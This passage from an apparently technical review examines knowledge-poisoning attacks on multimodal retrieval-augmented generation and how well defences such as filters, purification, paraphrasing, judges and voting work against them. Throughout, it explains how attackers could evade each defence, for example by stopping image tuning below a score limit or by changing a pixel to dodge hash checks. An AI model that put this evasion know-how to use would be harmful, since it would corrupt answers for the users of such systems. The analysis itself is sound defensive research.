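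This suggests looking for scores that are too high. Given the geometry of the modality gap, an image at the centre of CLIP's texts would score about 0.71 with a typical text, while genuine image-text pairs in models of this kind average about 0.31. An upper limit on scores might therefore catch an image made for a global attack that a lower limit misses. Ha and colleagues tested only a lower limit. An attacker who knew about an upper limit could stop tuning the image earlier, though it would then probably be retrieved less often.

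The dirty-label attack pairs the user's own picture with a false text, which should produce a larger mismatch. But CLIP mainly compares subjects, and in the Boeing example both the picture and the text are about aircraft. Liu and colleagues did not test this filter. In MM-MEPA, the caption attack, the attacker discards any caption that matches the picture too poorly, so a filter with a similar threshold would catch few of those that remain. When the system writes the captions itself, as in one of the designs that Vis-Poison attacked, the caption describes the edited picture, so the two match.

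Ha and colleagues also combined two signals in one detector, which flags an entry if its text has high perplexity or if feature squeezing detects a perturbation. They again aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Attack | Detection rate | Questions out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Local, black-box | 10.4% | 13 |
| Local, retriever access | 7.2% | 9 |
| Global, retriever access | 3.2% | 4 |
| Global, full access | 4.0% | 5 |

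At 5%, chance alone would produce about six alarms in 125. Only the 13 alarms for the black-box attack are clearly above that. The detector did no better than chance against the global attacks, even though those pictures consist of optimised noise. Oddly, it did best against the one attack that changed no pixels, so the alarms there probably came from the text or from some quality of generated pictures.

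### Does the entry stand apart from the others?

Outlier detection looks for embeddings far from the rest. Ha and colleagues reject it because a plot shows the embeddings of local and global poisoned images in different places, but they report no detection rates. A single outlier detector may well not catch both kinds, but the global image should be easy to find in CLIP because its embedding lies among those of texts.

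The measurements in *Mind the Gap* allow a rough estimate. Let a be the average of the image embeddings and b the average of the text embeddings. Their squared lengths equal the average similarities within each group, 0.47 and 0.51, and the distance between them is 0.82. Therefore:

a · b = (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2 = 0.154

An image in the direction of b has an average cosine of 0.154 / √0.51, or about 0.22, with the genuine images, while two genuine images average 0.47. A developer who compared each new picture with a sample of stored ones would probably notice the difference. The sample has to be drawn from the whole knowledge base, not just the retrieved results, because if five global entries fill all five places, they resemble one another closely and none stands out.

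A picture made for a local attack looks ordinary and lies among the others. In the medical attack M3Att, each poisoned scan lies near the centre of a cluster, so it is more typical than most genuine scans.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested seven filters against M3Att. The table shows how often the results for a chest X-ray from IU-XRay included at least one poisoned entry, with CLIP as the retriever.

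| Filter | What it removes | First result | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.56% | 75.87% |
| Image clustering | Pictures in very dense or very sparse groups | 30.88% | 72.94% |
| Text clustering | Texts in such groups | 33.33% | 75.87% |
| Image-text consistency | Pairs that match poorly | 29.87% | 57.89% |
| Perplexity | Texts that read unnaturally | 30.72% | 74.13% |
| Anomaly detection | Results unlike the others retrieved | 29.56% | 74.13% |
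| High-score limit | Results unusually similar to the query | 25.17% | 70.44% |
| Low-score limit | Results too unlike the query | 32.56% | 73.21% |

Most of the filters made little difference. The poisoned entries were genuine radiology reports that a language model had rewritten in the same style, so perplexity checks and text clustering had little to detect. A filter that removes low-scoring entries can't catch one that resembles the query closely enough to rank near the top. Text clustering slightly increased how often a poisoned entry ranked first, perhaps because it removed genuine entries that competed with the poison.

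The paper describes retrieval as largely unchanged under the clustering and consistency filters, but the consistency filter cut the top-five rate by nearly a quarter. This attacker leaves the signal that Ha and colleagues' attackers avoid, because it starts with a genuine scan and a matching report, then changes both. The high-score limit cut the first-result rate by a similar proportion. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for any filter, so readers cannot judge whether these reductions justified losing the genuine records that the filters removed.

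The researchers also asked two medical PhD candidates to find poisoned reports in pools of 200. They scored the results by F1, which is twice the number of poisoned reports found, divided by the number flagged plus the number present. With two poisoned reports in the pool, the average F1 was 0.087, the score a reader would get by flagging 21 reports and finding one of the two. With 20 poisoned reports, the average rose to 0.486. Flagging all 200 reports would have scored 0.02 and 0.18, so the readers did better than that, but not nearly well enough to clean a knowledge base. They judged only the text, and a radiologist who also had the scan might do better.

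### Is the entry too similar to the question?

A high-score limit should work better against an attacker who knows the question, because that attacker can make a poisoned entry more similar to the question than genuine entries are. In Ha and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned pictures were 31.2% more similar to the questions than the genuine ones on MultimodalQA, and 40.7% more similar on WebQA. An exact copy of the user's picture is even easier to spot. However, the attacker can avoid detection by increasing the similarity only until the entry ranks first.

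Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, use this signal in RAGuard, a detector for text-only systems. RAGuard splits each retrieved text in two and measures the perplexity of each half. It removes the text if the two scores differ greatly, if either score is very high, or if the whole text is too similar to the question. On a collection of 2,681,468 texts under the PoisonedRAG attack, RAGuard missed 3.8% of the poisoned texts, while a check on the perplexity of whole texts missed 40.7%. RAGuard wrongly removed 2.8% of the genuine texts.

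Using the detector for images would require more than changing the retriever. Many captions are a single sentence, and a perplexity score for half a sentence is unreliable. Images themselves have no words to score, so the detector would need another measure of what is normal. Feature squeezing is an obvious candidate, but Ha and colleagues' results show that it may not work. For document pages, the system would first have to extract the text.

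The similarity limit would also need recalibrating because of the modality gap. RAGuard's published rule is a poor model for this. It sets the limit at the 97.5th percentile of a random sample of 1,000 texts. In a collection of 2.7 million texts, about 67,000 would exceed that limit for any question, including all 15 that RAGuard retrieves and checks. The low false-alarm rate implies that the experiments used a different comparison. A version for images could instead set its limit using questions paired with their correct pictures.

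### Removing duplicates

An attacker who plants several entries for one question may reuse material across them. Liu and colleagues tested a simple countermeasure that computes each image's SHA-256 hash, a short code that identical files share, and keeps only one entry per hash. The figures below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with InfoSeek first and OVEN second.

| Attack | Poisoned share of retrieved entries, before → after | Attacker's answer, before → after |
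|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 100% → 33% / 100% → 33% | 98% → 54% / 96% → 78% |
| Clean-label | 97% → 97% / 95% → 95% | 94% → 94% / 88% → 88% |

The dirty-label attack reuses the user's picture in all five entries, so the filter removed four of them. Accuracy recovered to 42% on InfoSeek but only 12% on OVEN. The clean-label attack generates a separate picture for each entry, so the filter removed none.

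The dirty-label attacker could also easily avoid the loss by changing one colour value in one pixel, which gives the file a different hash but hardly changes the embedding. A developer would have to search for near-duplicates instead. Genuine collections contain many of those, such as several photographs of one building, so the search might remove genuine entries too. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on the same collection as above, TrustRAG, a text-only defence that groups similar retrieved texts, missed only 5.9% of PoisonedRAG's texts but removed 55.2% of the genuine ones.

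Duplicate removal does nothing against Ha and colleagues' local attack or their full-access global attack, because each adds only one entry per target. Their other global attack adds five. If each picture starts from different random noise, the hashes will differ, but the embeddings of all five will be close to the same point among the question embeddings, so a near-duplicate search on embeddings might find them.

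When an attacker attaches a false caption to a copy of a genuine picture, the two pictures' hashes match. A filter that compares hashes can then detect that the same picture has two captions, but not which caption is true, so it may delete the genuine entry.

### Cleaning every picture

In purification, the developer processes every picture in the knowledge base to remove any perturbation and keeps all the entries, so there is no need to detect which are poisoned. Liu and colleagues used a method that applies a linear transformation to disrupt the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to restore the picture's content. They purified all 335,135 images in OVEN along with the poisoned ones.

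Against the clean-label attack, purification cut the poisoned share of retrieved entries by 65 percentage points, to about 30%, and the rate of the attacker's answer by 66 points, to about 22%. These figures are almost identical to the 31% and 22% measured when the attacker never perturbed the picture, so purification seems to have removed the whole effect of the perturbation. The generated picture and the false text remained, and they still changed the answer to about one question in five.

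Purification did little to stop the dirty-label attack. The attack's retrieval rate fell by 26.7 points, perhaps because the purified copy no longer matched the user's picture exactly, but the rate at which the model gave the attacker's answer fell by only 4 points. This attack relies on a real photograph and a false text, and purification doesn't meaningfully change either. Duplicate removal and purification each weaken the form of the attack that the other leaves largely intact, so a developer might use both, though Liu and colleagues did not test the combination.

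Purification also damages genuine pictures. Without any attack, it lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%. Processing the collection took about 23 hours on four A100 graphics processors, or roughly one second of processor time per picture. Liu and colleagues consider this too much computation for large systems. However, a developer does most of the processing only once and can process new entries as they arrive, while the loss of accuracy affects every later question.

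They did not apply purification to a global attack. Purification would probably work against a hub made from an ordinary photograph with small pixel changes, because the restored photograph would no longer be unusually similar to the questions. Ha and colleagues' global pictures start as noise and have no original content to restore, so the outcome is harder to predict. Purification can't help against Vis-Poison, because the edited object is part of what the picture shows.

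### Does a global entry turn up for unrelated questions?

A global entry has to rank highly for unrelated questions to spoil every answer, and few genuine entries do that. A developer could keep a set of varied test questions and store the highest similarity that any current entry reaches for each. A new entry ranks first for a test question if its similarity exceeds the stored value, so the check takes one comparison per question.

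The table applies this idea to published retrieval rates, with 200 test questions. The last column is calculated by multiplication, not measured in an experiment.

| Entry | Share of general questions for which it ranks first | Expected number out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequently retrieved genuine photograph, ImageBind | 0.4% | About 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' global picture, ImageBind | 85.1% | 170 |
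| Zhang and colleagues' picture for one cluster of captions, ImageBind | 8.6% | 17 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' global page, ColPali | 10.3% | 21 |
| Shereen and colleagues' local page | 0% outside its target | 0 |

A limit of five would flag every poisoned entry in the table except the local one, and would not flag the genuine photograph. A global attacker couldn't avoid the check by changing the caption or adding better-quality pictures, because it measures the property the attack needs. The check doesn't measure whether an entry is true, so a developer would still have to review flagged entries. A company's general product overview, for example, might rank first for many questions for good reason.

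The medical attack spreads its effect over 40 entries, but even these may be retrieved often enough to stand out. On IU-XRay, at least one poisoned entry was in the top five for 75.87% of queries, so each of the 40 appeared for at least 1.9% of queries on average. The knowledge base held more than 4,000 entries, so with five retrieved per query, an average entry appeared for less than 0.13%. The poisoned entries therefore appeared at least 15 times as often as an average entry. The paper doesn't report how often the most common genuine scans appear, so it's unclear how many false alarms a limit on how often an entry can be retrieved would cause.

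None of the filters tested by Ha and colleagues or in the medical study counts retrievals in this way. Zhang and colleagues tested techniques that reduce hubness among genuine items, but these failed against adversarial hubs aimed at one concept, which need to rank highly only for related questions. An attacker can therefore make poisoned entries harder to detect by planting many that are each retrieved for fewer questions. A local attack targets only one question, so it produces no unusual count.

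## Can the system answer correctly while poisoned entries remain?

Filters miss many local attacks, so a developer has to expect some poisoned entries to stay in the knowledge base. The developer can still change how the system searches, how much material the generator receives and how the system arrives at its answer.

### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing was first used to protect against malicious prompts, because a prompt tuned for one effect often stops working when its wording changes. In a retrieval system, the defence uses a language model to reword the user's question before the search, so an entry prepared for the original wording might rank lower. In an example from Ha and colleagues, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" becomes "Who is the Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?"

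To test this, they had GPT-4o mini reword each MultimodalQA question five ways and searched with one version chosen at random. The table shows the results of their local attacks with LLaVA as the generator. Each cell gives the result for the original questions, then for the reworded ones.

| Attack and reranking | Poisoned entry retrieved | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, none | 36.0% → 40.0% | 22.4% → 24.8% | 41.6% → 38.4% |
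| Black-box, pictures only | 43.2% → 36.8% | 36.8% → 29.6% | 33.6% → 37.6% |
| Black-box, pictures and captions | 55.2% → 55.2% | 40.0% → 39.2% | 33.6% → 31.2% |
| Retriever access, none | 88.8% → 85.6% | 56.8% → 51.2% | 11.2% → 12.0% |
| Retriever access, pictures only | 60.8% → 60.0% | 47.2% → 40.0% | 23.2% → 24.8% |
| Retriever access, pictures and captions | 74.4% → 73.6% | 48.8% → 47.2% | 19.2% → 19.2% |

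The share of questions that received the attacker's answer fell by at most 7.2 percentage points, or nine of 125 questions. In the fourth row, the system gave the attacker's answer to seven fewer questions but the correct answer to only one more. Under the global attacks, accuracy never changed by more than three points.

Rewording a question has little effect because a useful search system must find the same material for different wordings, so its text encoder has to give them similar embeddings. Let s be the cosine similarity between the original and reworded questions, and c the similarity between an entry and the original question. If the component of the entry's embedding perpendicular to the original question's embedding is unrelated to the new wording, the entry's similarity to the reworded question is about s × c.

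Suppose s is 0.95, the poisoned picture scores 0.40 and the genuine one 0.31. Rewording the question lowers both scores by the same proportion, to about 0.38 and 0.29, so the poisoned picture still ranks first. The order is likely to change only when the two scores were already close. Rewording is even less likely to displace a global entry, because it lies near the centre of all the questions, including reworded ones.

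When the user also supplies a picture, rewording the question changes only part of the query. Liu and colleagues tested five rewordings of each question and left the pictures unchanged. The dirty-label attack, which copies the user's picture, still filled every place in the results, and how often the system gave the attacker's answer fell by only 3 percentage points on InfoSeek and 1 on OVEN.

The clean-label attack, which uses a generated and perturbed picture, also remained effective on OVEN when the questions were reworded. On InfoSeek, however, its retrieval rate fell from 97% to 79%, and the system gave the attacker's answer 74% of the time, down from 94%. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the benchmarks. One likely reason is that the attack relied more on the question's exact words on InfoSeek, where leaving those words out of the poisoned text had also reduced retrieval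 more. Even on InfoSeek, the system answered only 20% of the reworded questions correctly, compared with 96% without an attack.

Edemacu and Shokri likewise report that paraphrasing did not meaningfully weaken their attack with false captions.

Shereen and colleagues reworded the questions with a version of Llama 3.1 and reached the same conclusion for document pages. Their results support it for the global attack. With CLIP, the poisoned page still ranked first for 93% to 96% of the reworded questions, and the generators still gave the planted refusal almost every time they received the page.

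The results for the attack on one question are less clear. According to the paper, its retrieval and reply scores stayed the same, except that ColPali ranked the page first in 20% of runs instead of 60%. But the reply scores are lower for all nine retriever-generator pairs, and their average falls from 0.87 to 0.60.

Part of that fall may come from a change in the test. Failed one-question attacks scored about 0.46 in the main results, but the lowest average in the paraphrasing test was −0.09, which suggests that the target text was different, perhaps the fixed refusal. The paper's test of wider retrieval is a better comparison because its failed attacks scored similarly low. In that test, with the original questions, SmolVLM's replies scored 1.00 for pages tuned with CLIP, 0.77 with ColPali and 1.00 with GME. With reworded questions, they scored 0.80, 0.21 and 0.79 respectively.

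Rewording the question therefore seemed to weaken the attacker's control of the reply, even when the generator received the poisoned page directly. The local attacker had tuned the page's pixels to one exact wording, whereas the global attacker tuned them on 80 questions and so needed a pattern that works for new ones. A local attacker could probably regain control by tuning the page on several wordings of the question.

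Paraphrasing also makes searches slightly worse when there is no attack. The share of questions for which the right page ranked first fell from 21% to 17% with CLIP, from 67% to 61% with ColPali and from 58% to 51% with GME.

### Fetching more entries

If the generator receives five entries instead of one, a single poisoned entry is only a fifth of what it receives. Shereen and colleagues tested this with SmolVLM as the generator, first using poisoned pages tuned for a system that fetches one page, then pages tuned for one that fetches five. The table gives the average similarity between the replies and the attacker's text, where about 0 or below means the attack failed.

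| Questions under attack | Retriever | Tuned for one page, system fetches one | Tuned for one page, system fetches five | Tuned for five pages, system fetches five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | CLIP | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| One | ColPali | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| One | GME | 0.56 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| All | CLIP | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| All | ColPali | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| All | GME | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

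Fetching five pages defeated every attack tuned for one page. An attacker who expected five pages recovered a little over half of the effect with CLIP and almost none with the other two retrievers. The one-question attack on ColPali and the global attack on GME had already failed when the system fetched one page, so those two rows are not evidence about the defence.

Although the averages with CLIP were lower, the most successful page tuned for five still scored 1.00 in both attacks. An attacker who can test pages on copies of the models would add that page.

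The extra pages seem to help mainly by disrupting the perturbation, whether or not they are relevant, rather than by supplying the right evidence. Under the global attack, CLIP's top five included the right page for only about 43% of the questions, yet the planted refusal disappeared for almost all of them. The perturbation apparently depended on the poisoned page being the generator's only input, which would explain why tuning that page alongside others restored much of the effect.

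To tune a poisoned page for a generator that receives five pages, the attacker combines it with four random pages from their own sample. In a real search, the other four resemble the question, and one of them may contain the answer. With GME, a page tuned this way scored 0.81 in the one-question attack when it was the generator's only input, but −0.07 in the full system. The difference between the random pages and real search results could explain much of this drop, although some of it may come from retrieval instead. An attacker who tuned with realistic search results might do better.

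Fetching more entries also gives poison more chances to reach the generator. In the medical attack M3Att, a poisoned scan appeared in the top five results for more than twice as many queries as it did in first place. GME never ranked Shereen and colleagues' global page first but sometimes included it in the top five, where it did no visible harm to the replies. But a false report that reads like a genuine one may still have an effect in fourth or fifth place, because it doesn't depend on fragile pixel changes.

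An attacker can also respond by adding more entries. In Liu and colleagues' tests, planting ten entries instead of five restored the clean-label attack. A developer who keeps retrieving more entries has to process the extra material on every question, while the attacker only has to plant each added entry once. Wider retrieval therefore works best against attacks limited to one entry.

### Searching with the picture and the words separately

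Liu and colleagues tested three alternatives to searching with the user's picture and words combined, on 20 InfoSeek questions. The first searches with the picture alone, and the second with the words alone. The third runs both searches separately and gives the generator the top three results from each.

| Search | Accuracy without attack | Clean-label: share of results poisoned | Clean-label: attacker's answer | Dirty-label: share of results poisoned | Dirty-label: attacker's answer |
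|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and words combined | 95% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Picture only | 35% | 55% | 60% | 93% | 85% |
| Words only | 15% | 57% | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| Two separate searches, merged | 60% | 56% | 65% | 62% | 85% |

Each design weakens the attacks but also makes the search much less useful. A photograph of an aircraft can retrieve entries about other aircraft, and the words "Who developed this?" don't identify any aircraft. With words alone, the system answered only three of 20 questions correctly before any attack.

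Searching with words alone works best against the dirty-label attack because the copied picture can no longer produce an exact match. The reason clean-label entries do better in this search is less clear. The perturbation may help, because the attacker tuned the whole entry to a query that included the words, whereas the copied photograph is related only to the user's picture.

Merging the two searches preserves more accuracy than using either alone, but it doesn't filter out poisoned entries. Its share of poisoned results is the average of the shares from the two separate searches. For the clean-label attack, those shares are 55% and 57%, so the merged share is 56%. The generator receives six results per question, so on average between three and four of them are poisoned.

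Merging lowers accuracy by 35 points for all users when there is no attack, and it helps only on questions under attack. Under the clean-label attack, merging gave the attacker's answer to 65% of the questions, so it could have answered at most 35% correctly. Even if the combined search answered every attacked question wrongly, merging would produce more correct answers overall only if attackers targeted more than half of all the questions users ask. Merging could still be better if a planted answer does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it might in medicine. The figures are rough because each of the 20 questions counts for five points.

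If a system scores an entry's picture and caption separately, as Edemacu and Shokri assume, a smaller change is to raise α, the weight on the picture. A false caption that raises the caption's similarity by 0.4 would add 0.20 to the entry's score when α is 0.5 but only 0.08 when α is 0.8. However, raising α also makes changes to the picture more effective, so the developer can make one kind of attack harder only by making the other easier. A perturbation that raises the picture's similarity by 0.2 would add 0.10 to the score when α is 0.5 and 0.16 when α is 0.8.

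### Asking a model to check the answer

A developer can have a second model judge the result instead of changing the search. Shereen and colleagues used their three generators, all vision-language models, as judges and asked them three yes-or-no questions from *Beyond Text*: whether the answer is relevant to the question, whether the retrieved page could help answer it, and whether the answer agrees with the page.

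The table shows how often, on average, each judge approved the results of the one-question attack. The first figure in each cell is for the page's relevance and the second is for the answer's.

| Judge | Attack that ignores the judge | Attack tuned to pass other judges | Attack tuned to pass this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0% / 1% | 0% / 1% | 87% / 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1% / 3% | 1% / 3% | 100% / 100% |
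| SmolVLM | 63% / 22% | 63% / 20% | 99% / 99% |

InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL rejected nearly all the poisoned results. SmolVLM often accepted the page but usually rejected the answer. Results were similar for the global attack. An attacker who knew the judge could tune the page to pass it, but a page tuned to pass other judges did no better than one not tuned for any judge.

Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge doesn't make the system more robust, which is reasonable if the attacker knows every model in use, as their white-box attacker does. But their results also suggest that a judge unknown to the attacker would still reject the poisoned page, even if the attacker knows the retriever and the generator. This could realistically happen when a company builds its search on published models and chooses its judge privately. The protection would last only while that choice stayed secret,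 and an attacker might try to target several likely judges at once, an approach that partly worked against retrievers and generators.

The paper reports no approval rates for a system without poison, so the results don't show how often these judges reject good answers. A judge that rejected everything would also score close to 0% in the middle columns. The high rates for attacks tuned to the judge show that the judges can output "Yes", but they don't show that the judges do so for ordinary pages.

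The test may also have been easy. A false answer about the right subject should count as relevant to the question, but InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL approved only 1% to 3% of the answers in the one-question attack. Such a low rate would make sense if the target answer was again a refusal to reply. A refusal doesn't address the question, and the poisoned page was also unrelated to it, so a competent judge could easily reject both.

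A believable local attack would be much harder to detect with these three questions. For example, Ha and colleagues' false picture of *Twelfth Night* is supposed to show five characters. If it does and the system answers "five", the picture and the answer are both relevant to the question, and they agree with each other. A judge with no other source could correctly answer "Yes" to all three questions. Ha and colleagues' reranker already checks whether a picture and its caption are relevant, and it made their black-box attack more successful.

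Rejecting an answer doesn't provide a better one. If a global attack makes the generator refuse every question and the judge rejects every refusal, users still get no answers. To recover, the system would have to remove the suspicious page and try again with the others. A judge that examines the retrieved pages individually could do this, but it would need one more model run for each page.

### Answering from each entry separately

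When a generator receives all the retrieved entries together, one poisoned picture can change how it uses the rest, as in Ha and colleagues' full-access attack on WebQA. A system could avoid this by answering once from each entry and then combining the answers, so that the poisoned picture would affect only the answer based on it.

Xiang and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for text in RobustRAG. According to Shereen and colleagues, the system combines the separate answers either by finding their most common keywords or by averaging the probabilities for the next word. The method is certifiably robust, meaning its developers can prove a limit on what a given number of poisoned entries can do, whatever they contain.

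A simple vote shows how such a proof works. Suppose a system retrieves five entries about *Twelfth Night*, and each leads it to the correct answer, "three". If an attacker replaces one of these with a poisoned entry, at worst one vote changes to "five", and the correct answer wins by four votes to one. In the worst case, the correct answer still wins by three to two with two poisoned entries, but loses with three.

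In general, let n₁ be the number of votes for the correct answer without poison, n₂ the number for the most popular wrong answer, and m the number of poisoned entries in the results. Each poisoned entry can take a vote from the correct answer and give one to its rival, so the correct answer is certain to win if:

n₁ − m > n₂ + m, or m < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

| Votes for the correct answer and its rival, without poison | Poisoned entries the vote is certain to survive |
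|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 2 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 0, with no answer from the other four entries | 0 |

The proof holds regardless of how the attacker made the entries or what they know about the models, because even a perfectly tuned image gets only one vote.

The same reasoning applies to averaged probabilities. If the system averages over k entries, each entry can change a word's average probability by at most 1/k. If m of the entries are poisoned, the correct word is safe when its lead over every other word is greater than 2m/k. With one poisoned entry out of five, the lead has to exceed 0.4 for each word of the answer.

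Shereen and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on majority votes could easily detect their attack, because it adds only one page, but they didn't test this. They also warn that such methods slow the system down and may worsen its ordinary answers, as they say happened with the text-only versions.

Voting is harder with images mainly because often only one entry can answer the question, as in MultimodalQA and the AI document set. If the system retrieves that entry with four irrelevant ones, the correct answer may get a single vote (the last row of the table). One poisoned page with a false answer can then tie the vote, or win it by pushing the right page out of the results. Collections of text often repeat a fact in several places, so the correct answer can get more than one vote.

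Some questions also need several entries at once. Many WebQA questions, for example, ask for a comparison between two pictures. A system that answered from each picture separately would fail on these questions even without an attack, unless a later step combined the partial answers. That step would again have to process genuine and poisoned material together.

When the generator answers from each page separately and the system takes a vote, a planted refusal is easier to handle than a planted false answer. Suppose one page contains the answer, one makes the generator refuse and three are irrelevant. The generator should reply that it can't answer from the irrelevant pages, and the system has to ignore those replies or they would outnumber the correct answer. It would then ignore the planted refusal too, leaving the correct answer as the only vote. Answering from each page separately could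 therefore stop a global attack that adds one page and produces only refusals, provided the retriever still finds the right page. ColPali and GME placed the right page in the top five for 98% and 94% of the questions in the AI set, but CLIP did so for only 44%.

Voting would still give the wrong answer if the attacker supplied every entry that the generator receives, as in Liu and colleagues' attack, which supplies all three. To guarantee the correct answer against their five planted entries, the system would have to retrieve at least 11 entries, all of which would have to support that answer when no poison is present. It would also have to run the generator 11 times per question.

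After filtering, the text-only defence TrustRAG compares the retrieved material with the language model's own knowledge. This could help when an entry contradicts a well-known fact, such as who developed the Boeing 707. It would help less with recent or obscure subjects, where that knowledge is missing or unreliable.

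## How far do these results apply to deployed systems?

A deployed system may differ from the experimental ones in what it stores, what its users ask and who can add to it. In the four studies in the table below, the researchers built their own systems from separately available retrievers and generators, and put the poisoned entries into the knowledge base themselves. Some of the generators were commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none of the researchers attacked a product that a company runs for its customers.

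| Study | Entries in the knowledge base | Questions | Poisoned entries | Entries given to the generator | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | 229 and 2,115 | 125 and 1,261 | Local: one per question; global: one or five in total | 1 and 2 | Two open models from 2023–24 |
| Shereen and colleagues | 1,000 and 1,538 pages | 100 and 52 | One in total | 1, or 5 in one test | Three small open models from 2024–25 |
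| Liang and colleagues | 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 | 1,260 | One per question | 1, or 3 in one test | Six large models from 2025–26 |
| Liu and colleagues | 481,782 and 335,135 | 50 and 50 | Five per question | 3 | Eight models from 2024 or earlier |

The sizes for Ha and colleagues come from an earlier version of their paper, because the latest version no longer states them.

### The size of the knowledge base

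A poisoned entry has more competitors in a larger knowledge base. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding the same edited pictures to collections of different sizes. With CLIP as the retriever, the edited picture ranked first for 88.65% of questions among 1,000 COCO photographs, 74.60% among 10,000 and 66.75% among 30,000. The rate fell by roughly 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, it would be a little under half in a collection of 481,782. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a newer retriever, the rate fell only from 94.60% to 84.05% over the same range, and the same extrapolation gives about three quarters.

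The number of genuine entries that match the question as well as the poisoned one does matters more than the size of the collection. Liu and colleagues' poisoned entries filled nearly every place in the results even with almost half a million entries to search, because the attacker had the user's own picture. A furniture shop with 5,000 photographs may have 20 of the chair a user asks about, while 30,000 everyday scenes contain almost nothing about a particular Rembrandt. Results can also differ between collections of the same size. With captions by Llama 4 Scout, Liang and colleagues' edited picture ranked first for 57.2% of questions among 30,000 COCO photographs and for 67.0% among 30,000 from Flickr30k.

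### The choice of questions

Ha and colleagues kept only questions that their models could not answer unaided. People also ask deployed assistants easier questions, and attacks should succeed less often on those.

Liang and colleagues' results suggest how much harder it is to mislead a model on questions it can already answer. Half of their 1,260 questions were easy, meaning that two models had both answered them correctly without a picture, and half were hard, meaning that both models had failed. When the generators received the poisoned picture directly, they gave the attacker's answer to 63.3% of the easy questions and 76.4% of the hard ones. If prior knowledge weakened Ha and colleagues' local attack in the same proportion, adding back the 104 discarded MultimodalQA questions would lower its highest success rate from 56.8% to about 52%. This estimate is rough because the models and pictures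 were different, but it suggests that selecting the questions accounts for only a few points of the local success rate.

The selection of questions probably matters more for the global attack that only removes evidence. A model that can answer correctly without retrieval may still do so when the retrieved picture is noise, so accuracy should fall less on an ordinary mix of questions than it did in the experiment.

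Testing an attack on more questions gives a more precise success rate. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 questions, the measured rate is 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 1,260 questions, a rate near 70% has a margin of about 2.5 points either way. Neither interval accounts for the chance that real users ask different kinds of questions from those in the benchmark.

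### How much genuine evidence the generator receives

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the attacker could fill every place in the results with poisoned entries. In most of the other tests, the generator received only the top-ranked entry, so when a poisoned entry ranked first, no other entries could influence the answer. Many deployed systems pass several entries to the generator, which would make the attack harder for someone who can plant only one.

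To test this, Liang and colleagues took 180 cases in which the poisoned picture ranked first and gave the generators the top three pictures instead of one. The generators then gave the attacker's answer 63.1% of the time on average, down from 70.6%. The drop ranged from 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. This small drop contrasts with Shereen and colleagues' result, in which fetching five pages defeated attack pages tuned for a system that fetches one. A perturbation may stop working when the generator receives other material, but an edited object remains visible.

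However, the other two pictures in this test came from COCO and would rarely have shown the subject of the question, so they diluted the false evidence without contradicting it. A knowledge base that also held the unedited painting would be a better test of a real system.

### What a large text benchmark found

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* directly tested how plentiful genuine evidence affects poisoning attacks, but only on text. Its test suite, RAG Security Bench, covers 13 attacks and seven defences. The researchers ran the attacks on five collections of questions and texts, with 100 target questions for each type of attack. They then expanded each collection to a medium and a large version by adding texts that contain the correct answers, while keeping the questions the same.

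The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions, a collection built from real search queries. The system retrieved five texts, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers.

| Attack | Attacker's aim | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | A chosen wrong answer | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | A chosen wrong answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
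| JamInject | A refusal | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| AgentPoison | A refusal when the question contains a trigger phrase | 99% | 5% | 3% |

For most questions in the original collection, the system retrieved only one text with the correct answer, which left up to four places for poisoned texts. In the expanded collections, true texts took many of those places. PoisonedRAG's retrieval F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. Its success rate fell faster than its retrieval score, so the true texts probably also helped the model reject the poisoned texts that were still retrieved. CorruptRAG-AK, which makes each planted text persuasive enough to work alone, held up best. On the large expansion of another collection, MS-MARCO, it still succeeded for 44% of questions.

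The multimodal experiments resemble the original collections more than the expanded ones, because few genuine entries can answer each question. Even in Shereen and colleagues' ESG set, a question has only 2.5 relevant pages on average. A company with many photographs and documents about its main products may therefore be safer than the published rates suggest. The experiments are probably more realistic for rare products or obscure paintings, and rare subjects are one of the main reasons for using retrieval.

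The benchmark study also adapted several single-modality attacks to multimodal systems and tested them alongside the attack by Liu and colleagues. It concluded that multimodal systems remain vulnerable because they retrieve and use material in much the same way as text systems, and that current retrievers and vision-language models do not resist poisoned content well. But the ten expanded collections contain only text, so they don't show whether extra genuine pictures would protect a multimodal system as well as extra texts protected these collections.

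Among the defences, TrustRAG did best on the original Natural Questions, where it held every attack to a success rate of 6% or less, with accuracy under attack between 67% and 82%. TrustRAG itself appears to lower accuracy. With texts from Phantom, an attack that failed completely on this system, the system answered 99% of questions correctly without a defence and 82% with TrustRAG. RobustRAG, which answers from each text separately, reduced the success rate of the chosen-answer attacks to between 23% and 31%, but the system then answered only 39% to 46% of those questions correctly.

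### Conversations and optional retrieval

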